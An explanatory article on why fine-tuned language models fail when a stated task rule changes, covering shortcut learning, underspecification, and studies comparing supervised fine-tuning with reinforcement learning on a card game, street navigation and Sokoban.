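# Why fine-tuned models fail when task rules change

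## Fine-tuning, changed conditions and shortcuts

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a large pretrained model to a particular task. It works well by the ordinary measure, which is how accurately the model answers new examples that resemble the ones it trained on. But the same model may fail when the jack in a card game has a different value, when a command has a new name, or when familiar pictures appear in new colours. Researchers have found such failures in language models, image classifiers and robots. They disagree about how much the failures come from the training method and how much from the choice of training examples.

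### Two ways to train a pretrained model

The models discussed here are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term for models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. This broad training, called pretraining, mostly needs no human labels. For example, the developers of the language model BERT hid words in ordinary sentences and trained the model to predict them. Some pretrained models can do a new task passably from a description in the prompt, without further training. The base model for a round of fine-tuning is the model as it was before that round.

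In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect pairs of an input x and a reference answer y, and adjust the model's weights θ so that the reference answers become more probable. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give the standard loss, the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer. In slightly simpler notation it is

L(θ) = E[ −log p(y | x; θ) ]

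where p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model assigns to y when the input is x, and E is the average over the training pairs. Training lowers this number. A reference answer with probability 0.98 adds about 0.02 to the average, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.02 adds 3.9. The loss is therefore small when the model gives high probability to the answers in the data, and a confident departure from them is expensive.

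Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but developers usually compute it only on the words of the answer. A sentence in the prompt can therefore influence SFT only by helping the model predict the answer, and a sentence that is the same in every training prompt does not help the model tell one answer from another.

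Reinforcement learning (RL) with a checker trains a model on its own answers. For each question, the model produces several complete answers, or rollouts. A program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution, and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training step then makes the rewarded answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, E[ R(x, y) ], where y is now an answer sampled from the model and R(x, y) is the reward the checker gives it.

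SFT trains the model to imitate one given answer, including its wording, while RL reinforces any answer the model writes that the checker accepts. Lambert describes this as the difference between matching completions and matching answers. SFT on instructions usually passes over its data once or twice, whereas RL may return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. RL also depends on the base model already having some success. If every rollout for a question fails, or every one succeeds, comparing them provides no information.

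### Changed surface, changed rule

Two kinds of change can make a fine-tuned model fail. A surface change alters the appearance or wording of the input but not the correct answer. For example, a cat photographed at night is still a cat. A rule change alters the stated rule, so the same situation requires a different answer.

Let P(X) stand for how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) for how the answer depends on the input. In standard statistical terms, covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed, and concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) uses "concept shift" in this narrow sense, but notes that some writers use it for any change in distribution.

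A surface change is a covariate shift. A rule change is a concept shift if X means the situation alone. But when the prompt states the rule, X is the whole prompt, and the correct answer depends on X in the same way before and after the change. Since only the prompts have changed, the rule change is then a covariate shift, though an extreme one, because the new prompts never occurred in training.

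If nobody told the model about the new rule, we would expect wrong answers and learn little about the model from them. If the prompt states the rule, a model that reads it has everything it needs to adapt, so a wrong answer is more informative.

The usual measure of concept shift compares, at each input, the correct answer in training with the correct answer in the test. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this comparison is ill-defined for test inputs outside the range of the training data, because the training distribution is compatible with any answer there. The paper instead pairs test inputs with mostly nearby training inputs and compares the answers within each pair. Under this measure, a prompt that differs from a training prompt by one word of the rule would probably be paired with that training prompt, and the difference in answers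 would count as concept shift. This would depend heavily on how one measures the distance between two prompts.

### Why a constant rule leaves the answer open

The gap that Chen and Xia describe is also why we should expect failures. Let the input be a pair (r, s), where r is a rule and s is a situation, and let f(r, s) be the right answer. Suppose that every training example uses the same rule, r₀. The function g(s) = f(r₀, s) ignores the rule in the input and always answers as r₀ requires. It matches f on every training example, so a model that computes g can reach the same training loss as a model that computes f.

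In a simple example, each situation is a pair of numbers. The correct answer is the larger number under rule r₀ and the smaller number under rule r₁.

| Situation s | Right answer under r₀ (larger) | Right answer under r₁ (smaller) | g(s), under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 and 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the training set contains the three situations under r₀ only. If one model computes f, another computes g, and each gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.98, both have a loss of about 0.02. Under r₁, the first model gets all three situations right, while the second gets only the pair of sixes right, because the two rules agree there. A test of a rule change therefore needs situations in which the rules disagree. Other functions also fit the training set. Even among functions that always return one of the two numbers, four fit it perfectly,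 since each of the first two situations leaves a free choice under r₁.

A million more pairs under r₀ would fit f and g equally well. One example under r₁, say 2 and 5 with the answer 2, distinguishes them. The model that computes g gives that answer a probability of at most 0.02, so its average loss over the four examples rises from 0.02 to about 1. The data still don't identify f uniquely, because they also fit a function that returns the smaller number for this one pair and the larger number everywhere else.

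The argument does not depend on the SFT loss. A checker that always applies r₀ also gives g full reward, so RL on the same prompts leaves the same tie. If RL does better than SFT after a rule change, the cause must be either which of the tied functions each method tends to reach from a given base model or a difference in their training data.

The same reasoning applies to a feature c that does vary in training, if each value of c occurs with only one answer. A function of c alone then fits the data as well as f does. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke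 the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position. Shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, and so would a count of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

The link between position and shape is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such a correlation as one that "only holds because of the specific data generation process". A model takes a shortcut when it answers by relying on a spurious correlation or on a condition that never varied in training. The shortcut works on the training data but fails when the correlation or condition changes.

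Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but 2 of 35 when it could not.

Real correlations are seldom perfect, and this can make the problem worse. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the first, the shortcut is more accurate than the intended solution on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect knowledge that is not in the picture, so the most accurate classifier for that data has to use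 them. In the second, which they call underspecification, the shortcut and the intended solution are equally accurate, and the data contain too little to separate them. A constant rule is a case of underspecification. Nothing in the training data favours g over f, so a developer can ask for f without losing accuracy on the original task. Which of the equally accurate solutions the network learns depends on the network and its training, including which feature is easier to learn.

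### What held-out data miss

Developers normally check a model on held-out examples, a random part of the data that they set aside before training. These examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source and follow the same rules as the training examples. If every example in the collection uses r₀, so does every held-out example, and f and g get the same score on all of them. If position correlates with shape in the collection, it also does in the held-out part. The check catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the held-out examples too.

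D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained the same systems several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. The resulting models did about equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. This happened in applications ranging from medical imaging to language processing. If the training data had forced the same defect on every model, they should all have failed in the same way. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports an argument by Reizinger and colleagues that fine-tuned models with equal test loss can also behave in markedly different ways in real use.

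A test can distinguish f from g only if it is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training examples in some stated way. The simplest design changes one thing and keeps the rest of the situation fixed. The answer should change when the rule does, but not when only the colour or background does. Both kinds of test are needed, because a model that computes g passes every colour test and still fails under r₁.

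### Why pretraining gives some hope

The argument so far shows that fine-tuning data under one rule allow a model to ignore the rule, but not that the model will do so. A foundation model may have already learned to follow written instructions during pretraining, and general models have become good at this. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave planning problems to several language models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, against 234 for the strongest conventional planning program. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the task descriptions, leaving only the stated rules to work from, Gemini's performance fell but remained competitive with the best planners.

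*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) also supports this with a theorem about logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so if a feature is zero in every training input, its weight keeps its starting value. The fine-tuning data therefore determine the model's behaviour within their own range, but how it extends beyond that range depends on the starting weights. For example, if a feature is 0 under r₀ and 1 under r₁, fine-tuning on r₀ alone leaves its weight at the pretrained value.

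The theorem implies that pretraining should help with new conditions but not with biased data, and the experiments of Cohen-Wang and colleagues on photographs mostly agree. When they tinted the training photographs according to their labels and then broke that link in the test, pretrained models were hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Pretraining helped substantially when the tint was new in the test or the photographs were upside down. Changing the fine-tuning examples did help with biased data. In a hair-colour task, fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced photographs gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on the whole of a large collection of celebrity portraits.

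Evidence from text is more mixed. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretraining helped against spurious cues, because pretrained models generalised better from the few training examples that contradicted the cue. They did not extrapolate to patterns absent from the training data. This result is discouraging for fine-tuning with a constant rule, where no examples contradict the cue, although the language models of 2020 were far weaker at following instructions than current ones.

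The theorem offers limited protection because it covers a model in which each feature has its own weight. A large network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes the r₀ answer more probable can also change the response to r₁. The base model may use the rule correctly but stop doing so during fine-tuning, and only an experiment can show whether this happens.

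## A card game in which the face cards change value

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game and a navigation task to test how fine-tuned models handle rule changes. They trained copies of one model under a single rule, some with SFT and some with RL, and then tested them under a different rule stated in the prompt. In all four comparisons, further SFT made the model worse under the new rule and RL made it better. The title became a slogan, and several later studies tried to explain or overturn the result.

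### The game

The card game, GeneralPoints, is a version of the 24 puzzle. The model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using the value of each card exactly once. Every hand had a solution. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one face card. The prompt gave the current values in both cases.

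For a hand of 4, 5, 7 and king, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24 is correct under the training rule, which counts the king as 10. The new rule counts it as 13, so the same formula gives (7 − 5) × 13 + 4 = 30, and a correct answer is now (13 − 5) × (7 − 4) = 24. Leaving the 10 in the old formula also fails, because the checker accepts only the cards' values under the new rule. A model that ignores the stated rule and always counts a king as 10 therefore gets every test hand wrong.

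The test hands probably appeared in the model's training data. If we ignore suits and order, a pack of cards allows only 1,820 different hands of four. Lin and colleagues put the SFT training set at 800,000 examples, so an average hand would come up more than 400 times. The model has very likely trained on 4, 5, 7 and king, with an answer that counts the king as 10, before it is tested on the same hand. Lin and colleagues class this test as a mixed change because both the rule and the arithmetic on numbers above 10 are new.

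In the paper's printed examples of the test prompt, the opening gives the new values, but the description of the answer format still says that face cards count as 10. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, and their prompt template has a placeholder for the rule at this point. The contradiction is therefore probably just a mistake in the printed examples. If it was also in the real test prompts, it would have caused some of the errors.

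### One start, two kinds of training

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta with about 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. The project's code, which LeslieTrue (2025) released on GitHub, uses the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained to follow general instructions.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model on the task with SFT so that it would answer in the required format. They then trained this checkpoint further with either RL or more SFT, still using only the training rule. Each task had its own starting checkpoint, and that checkpoint's score under the new rule is the baseline for both methods.

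For RL, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the model changes in one update. In the card game, the checker gave 5 points for a correct formula. It deducted 1 point for a valid formula with the wrong total, 2 for a formula with numbers not on the cards, and 3 for any other invalid formula.

PPO then compares the reward with an estimate of what the model would normally get from that position. The difference is the advantage, A, which is positive when the answer did better than expected. Let r be the new probability of a piece of the answer divided by its old probability. As Jin and colleagues set out, PPO maximises the average of

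min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, the model gains by making the answer up to 20% more probable, but a larger increase brings no further benefit in that step.

The model also had up to five attempts at each hand, and the hand ended once it found a correct formula. After a wrong answer, the checker returned a short message that the formula was incorrect. The next prompt contained the original task and all earlier answers and checker messages. In the test, a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, for both the SFT and RL models.

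During training, the checker applied only the old rule and would have deducted 2 points for a formula that counted a king as 13. RL therefore did no more than SFT to train the model to read the values in the prompt.

The researchers compared the two methods at equal compute rather than with equal amounts of training data. They estimated that training on one token, a word or part of a word, takes 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and that generating one takes 2N. For the card game, they estimated that RL generates about six tokens for every token it trains on. Each RL training token therefore takes 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations, against 6N for SFT. At equal compute, the SFT copy trains on about three times as many tokens after the shared start. For navigation, the ratio is 2.7.

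Matching SFT and RL on compute is reasonable for comparing their efficiency, but it gives SFT more training and so more opportunity to lose abilities the starting checkpoint had. Matching them differently can change the result. For example, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many rollouts as RL and found that SFT then transferred from maths to other subjects about as well as RL.

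### Compass directions become left and right

The second task uses V-IRL, an environment built from real street views. The model follows written directions along a route and chooses at each point whether to go forward, turn or stop. The training routes came from a collection of 1,000 routes in New York City. In one version the prompt describes nearby landmarks in words, and in the other the model has to recognise them in photographs.

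In training, the model gave each turn as one of eight compass directions. In the test, the permitted turns were "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right", with "slightly" meaning 45 degrees instead of 90. The prompt listed the permitted actions each time.

A typical navigation instruction is to turn left to face east. The correct action is "east" under the training rule and "left" under the new one. Both words are in the instruction, so the model often only has to pick the other one. The card game is much harder because the model must change a card's value and then find a new formula. Navigation is therefore the clearer test of whether a model uses the stated rule, and the starting checkpoints did far better on it than on the card game.

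### Results under the new rules

The card scores below are the percentage of hands solved. The navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

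The largest change is the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation. The score is probably this low because a route ends when the model fails both of its attempts at a step. All the example routes in the paper begin with a turn, so a model that kept using compass directions would fail there and never reach the many points where "forward" is the right action under either rule.

The model makes this mistake in one example from the image version. The prompt offers only left and right turns, the instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and the model answers "northwest". It identifies the correct part of the instruction but gives the answer that would have been right in training.

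The evidence does not support Lambert's stronger claim that SFT "destroys the spatial reasoning the base model already had". The 80.8% comes from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT, so it does not measure the base model's ability. The model had stopped using the list of permitted actions, but SFT continued to improve its performance with compass directions, which suggests that it could still navigate.

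In navigation with images, neither method completed more than about 1% of whole routes under the new rule. This is unsurprising when 45% of steps are correct, because a ten-step route would then succeed about 0.03% of the time if errors were independent. RL improved accuracy on single steps, but the model would still be of little use to anyone trying to reach a destination.

With cards as images, SFT did badly under the training rule as well. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates, some with parts of the model frozen, and none climbed past 30%. They suspect that SFT fitted the reasoning text and neglected the recognition of the cards. The low score under the new rule may therefore reflect poor card reading as much as attachment to the old values. (The researchers studied vision separately by training on black suits and testing on red ones.)

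### How much did RL gain on the cards?

Under the new rule, RL added 3.5 points for cards as text and 3.0 for cards as images. Even after RL, the model failed on 85% of the text hands with five attempts at each. Jin and colleagues report gains under the training rule of 15.3 points for text and 27.4 for images, so less than a quarter of the improvement carried over for text and about a ninth for images. RL looks much better on navigation. In text, it added 15.0 points under the training rule and 11.0 under the new one. With images, it added 3.3 points under the training rule and 9.3 under the new one.

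RL's gains on cards may also be partly noise. Chu and colleagues estimate the standard error of a score P as √(P(1 − P)/N), where N is the number of test examples, but they do not give N for the cards. In the repeat by Jin and colleagues, the new-rule scores in their sweep of a second model are all multiples of 1/234, which suggests a test of 234 hands. With independent samples of that size, the rise from 11.5% to 15.0% would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, nearly as large as the gain. The fall to 3.4% after SFT would be more than three standard errors. RL's scores rose in all four comparisons, which counts in its favour, but we should be much more confident of the SFT decline than of the RL gain on cards.

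In a separate set of RL runs on text cards, all with the same compute, Chu and colleagues allowed the model one, three, five or ten attempts. The gain under the new rule rose from 0.48 points with one attempt to 5.99 with ten. They conclude that more rounds of checking improve generalisation.

A simpler explanation fits these numbers about as well. Suppose attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance of solving a hand within five attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The starting score of 11.5% corresponds to p = 2.4%, and the RL score of 15.0% to p = 3.2%. We can use these values to predict the gain for other numbers of attempts.

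| Attempts allowed | Reported gain (points) | Predicted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 6.1 |

The prediction assumes that each reported gain compares the model with its own starting performance, using the same number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and some hands are harder than others, so the close match could be partly luck. Still, the prediction shows that the reported pattern does not require the model to learn anything from the checker's messages. An improvement of less than one point on each of ten attempts would be enough.

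RL could also raise the score without teaching the model to read the rule. A model solves a test hand only if it assigns the right values and then finds a formula, and training could improve either step. For illustration, suppose the starting checkpoint used the new values in 40% of hands and solved 29% of those, or about 11.5% of all hands. If RL raised the 29% to 37.5% and left the 40% unchanged, the model would solve 15.0% of all hands because it was better at arithmetic, even though it applied the new rule no more often. The large gains under the training rule make this plausible.

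The evidence therefore supports the slogan's claim about SFT more directly than its claim about RL. SFT models performed worse than the checkpoints they started from, and in text navigation the drop was enormous. That RL learned the new rule is an interpretation, because the starting checkpoints could already use the rule at least some of the time, and in text navigation most of the time. RL may have preserved that ability while it improved the rest of the task.

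### Where RL failed

Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the text cards failed to improve. The untuned model tended to write long, rambling answers in the wrong format. In one example, it began a Python program to search through every combination of the cards and ran out of space before reaching an answer. The checker found no formula to reward, so RL had nothing to reinforce. This result may not hold for other models. Chu and colleagues point out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded with RL without prior SFT on a different base model.

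Too much SFT was also a problem. The researchers started RL from a navigation checkpoint with so much SFT that, when given images, it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. RL did not restore its score, and the model kept answering in compass directions. This is unsurprising because compass directions still earned full reward in training.

RL therefore helped only when it started from a model that had learned the answer format but could still respond to a changed rule. In every successful run, the model had learned the format through SFT. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe SFT as necessary for RL on this model.

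### The method or its data?

The SFT and RL copies differed in their training data as well as their training objective. The RL copy practised on its own mistakes and saw the checker's messages, as it would in the test, while the SFT copy saw only correct first answers. This might have put SFT at a disadvantage, so Chu and colleagues ran SFT on text-card examples whose prompts included earlier errors and the checker's replies. Performance under the new rule still declined. They took this as evidence that memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data".

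The experiment makes unfamiliarity with the feedback a less likely explanation. But its conclusion about data is too broad, because only the attempts became more varied. The face cards kept the same value, so the shortcut still worked. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data would also require varying the rule during SFT.

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their tests measure accuracy under a new rule rather than copying. When a model answers 4, 5, 7 and king with (7 − 5) × 10 + 4, it may be repeating a formula it saw hundreds of times in training or working out a new one with the king's old value of 10. Both give the same wrong answer, so the success rate can't be used to distinguish them. In navigation, where the instructions differ from route to route, the model seems to have learned a habit of answering in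 compass directions rather than memorised particular examples.

Jin and colleagues reproduced the advantage of RL over the final SFT model, but they also found that accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell. The size of the gap therefore depends on the checkpoint at which researchers stop SFT and begin RL.

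## Renamed commands and prompts that never vary

Lin and colleagues varied the rule during SFT, which the card experiment had not done. They fine-tuned two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Models trained on prompts that never varied failed after a rule change, much as Chu and colleagues had found. Training with the same loss on varied prompts produced models that followed new rules most of the time, provided the new rule did not also require unfamiliar arithmetic.

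### Sokoban with new commands

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The prompt shows the grid, explains the symbols and gives the commands, and the model replies with one move at a time. The model solves a puzzle if every box reaches a marked square within 30 moves.

Lin and colleagues used a search program to solve puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid with one box. They paired each position with the program's next move, which gave them 3,981 training examples. The reference answers contained only the move, with no reasoning, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right".

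For the test, the researchers renamed the commands in the prompt. One version used the numbers 1 to 4, another used the letters A to D, and a third used an arbitrary mixture in which an asterisk meant up, an ampersand meant down, 1 meant left and M meant right. The puzzles were no harder than before, and a model that knew the right move only had to look up its new name in a list of four. This makes the test more like the navigation task than the card game.

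With the usual commands, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles and Llama solved 92%. Neither model solved any puzzles with any of the three sets of new names.

The researchers also measured how often a reply was valid, meaning it used a permitted command, whether or not the move was good. Validity was high early in training and then fell rapidly, so the models could use the new names at first but used them less as fine-tuning continued.

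### Scoring by the old rule

If the success rate is 0, the model may have ignored the new names, or the unfamiliar prompt may have disrupted its play altogether. Lin and colleagues separated these explanations with what they call fake environments. The prompt states the new rule, for example that 1 means up, but the game still accepts only the old commands. When the right move is up, the game rejects the answer "1" from a model that follows the prompt, but moves the player if the model ignores the new rule and answers "up". The researchers let the model keep playing and counted the puzzles it solved.

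Comparing this score with the ordinary score under the new rule gives three simple patterns.

| What the model does | Score by the new rule | Score by the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the new rule and solves the task | High | Near 0 |
| Ignores the new rule but solves the task | Near 0 | High |
| Can no longer solve the task | Near 0 | Near 0 |

On Sokoban, both models clearly fit the second pattern. Scored by the old rule, Qwen solved 0.93 of the puzzles and Llama 0.90, almost as many as with the original prompt. They could still plan a route and push the box, but they used the old names for the moves.

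For the card game, the researchers trained on 10,000 examples in which face cards were worth 10, then tested prompts that made them all worth 5 or all worth 7. Llama again fits the second pattern. It solved 71% of the hands under the training rule. When the prompt gave either new rule, it solved none of the hands by that rule and 68% by the old one.

Qwen rarely fell back on the old rule. It solved 61% of hands under the training rule and about a quarter under the new ones, where it gave answers that were correct by the old rule on only 1% of hands. Most of its errors must therefore have had another cause. It may have applied the new values and then failed to find a formula. Under the training rule, roughly three-quarters of random hands contain at least one card worth 10, so a model that answers without written reasoning gets much more practice with tens than with, say, several fives. The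 explanation that SFT ties a model to the old rule fits Llama on this task much better than Qwen.

### Varying the rule during training

Prompt diversity means varying the stated rule or command names across the training examples. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the usual commands with four randomly chosen words. The prompt gave the meaning of each word, and the reference answer was the word for the correct move.

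This lets a model that uses the rule achieve a lower loss than one that ignores it. A model that ignored the definitions could give the right word a probability of only 1/4 on average, even if it recognised the four possible words. Its loss would be at least 1.39 per answer, whereas a model that used the definitions could bring its loss close to 0.

After this training, Qwen solved 0.84 to 0.92 of the puzzles with the new names, and Llama solved 0.85 to 0.91. Both scored 0 when judged by the old rule. The improvement is especially convincing because the models had trained with words but also succeeded with numbers, letters and punctuation marks. However, Qwen's score with the usual commands fell from 0.98 to 0.91, and on a larger grid from 0.64 to 0.53.

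The tests don't rule out a smaller shortcut, however. The paper's example of a varied prompt lists the definitions in the order up, down, left, right, as do all three test versions. If the training prompts always used that order too, a model could learn to give the third name in the list whenever the correct move was left, and it would pass every one of these tests without using the definitions. Testing with the list shuffled would show whether the model relied on this shortcut.

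In the card game, the researchers used some prompts that made all the face cards 8 or all of them 9, and others that made the jack 7, the queen 8 and the king 9. On hands with face cards worth 5 or 7, the success rates rose to between 0.64 and 0.72. Llama had scored 0 on both, and varying the prompts seems to have fixed the same problem as in Sokoban. Qwen had shown almost no tendency to keep using the old rule, so losing that tendency can't be the main reason its score rose from about 0.24 to 0.70. Practice with a wider range of numbers may have improved its arithmetic. Its score under the original rule also rose, from 0.61 to 0.78.

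*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) used an earlier form of this idea. It fine-tuned four of Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets, replacing the usual labels with about 30,000 arbitrary symbols so that the models had to work out what each symbol meant from examples in the prompt. The training made the models better at learning from such examples. On some datasets, it also restored their ability to follow reversed labels, which earlier instruction tuning had weakened.

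Fine-tuning with a constant prompt can make a model less sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per run, then tested them with paraphrases and measured the standard deviation of their scores. Fine-tuning reduced this deviation by about 54–71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, while the changes in the 8-billion-parameter version were too small to distinguish from zero.

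This is compatible with the Sokoban result, since a paraphrase changes only the wording of an instruction. A model whose output did not depend on the instruction would have a standard deviation of 0 across paraphrases. Low sensitivity to paraphrase is therefore no evidence that a model's output will change when the instructed task changes.

### Training on written reasoning

Lin and colleagues also trained models on examples with a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. To create these examples, they used RL to train another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task. They sampled 16 answers from it for every question and used the correct ones for SFT.

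The tables give the fraction of puzzles or hands solved. Under "Varied prompts", the answers contain no reasoning. Under "Reasoning", the prompt stays constant. "Both" combines varied prompts with reasoning.

| Sokoban | Usual commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Old-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen: varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
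| Qwen: reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Qwen: both | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen: RL | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Llama: answers only | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama: varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Llama: reasoning | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Llama: both | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Llama: RL | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |

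| Cards | Face cards 10 | All 5 | All 7 | 11, 12, 13 | With a number from 14 to 19 | Old-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: answers only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen: varied prompts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Qwen: reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Qwen: both | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Qwen: RL | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
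| Llama: answers only | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Llama: varied prompts | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Llama: reasoning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Llama: both | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Llama: RL | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0 |

Reasoning alone worked very well for cards and much less well for renamed commands. When the prompt never varies, a model can still fit the training data without reading the rule, so the reasoning must have affected which solution the models learned. It probably helped more with cards because reasoning about them begins by copying their values from the prompt, and a model that has learned to do this will copy new values too. In Sokoban, the model can reason about going up or left in ordinary words and needs the list of commands only for the last word of its reply. Llama seems to have switched between the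 new and old commands, since it solved 0.43 of the puzzles with numbered commands and 0.32 when the program accepted only the old ones.

### What the original card test measures

Varied prompts without reasoning barely helped on the original test, where face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13. Qwen solved 7% of the hands and Llama 6%, although both solved about 70% when face cards were worth 7. Reasoning with a constant prompt raised both to 86% on the original test.

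The results on hands with a number from 14 to 19 explain the difference. This test adds larger numbers without redefining the face cards, yet the models trained only on answers solved just 0.02 of the hands. Numbers they had never used as card values were enough to make them fail. This supports Lin and colleagues' description of the 11-12-13 test as a mixed change. Prompt diversity helps a model read the new rule, while written reasoning also helps it calculate with unfamiliar numbers.

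A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the rule. Llama had both problems, and either alone would have kept its score near 0.

### Has SFT caught up with RL?

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match or exceed RL when the training data are right. In their tables, SFT with varied prompts and reasoning beats RL on every rule change. The Sokoban result without reasoning is the best evidence for their claim about data. They changed the prompts and the matching answers but kept the same training loss, and the success rate rose from 0 to about 0.9. This contradicts Chu and colleagues, who attributed the failure to SFT itself rather than its data.

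The comparison with RL is much weaker, because the reasoning examples came from a model that the researchers had already trained with RL on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues say their recipe has the advantage of needing no online exploration, in which a model tries out its own answers, but the model that wrote the examples had already done that exploration. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that comparisons of SFT and RL must state where the demonstrations came from, because the same loss can apply to human answers, search results or samples filtered by a reward. The source also mattered when Hou and colleagues trained models on maths. Examples from an RL-trained version of the same base model transferred better to other subjects than examples from a stronger model did.

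The prompts were not matched either, because the tables include no RL run with varied prompts. The fairest comparison is therefore between RL and SFT with reasoning, both under a constant prompt. On cards, SFT scored higher on all the changed values. On renamed commands, Qwen averaged 0.58 after SFT and 0.67 after RL. These results suggest that SFT on good reasoning examples is competitive with RL, but not that it is generally better.

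The RL baseline for Llama on Sokoban is too weak to be useful, because the model solved only 43% of the puzzles even with the usual commands. The reward may partly explain this, since it gave full credit only for the move the search program had chosen and almost none for an equally good alternative. This removes one of RL's usual advantages over imitation.

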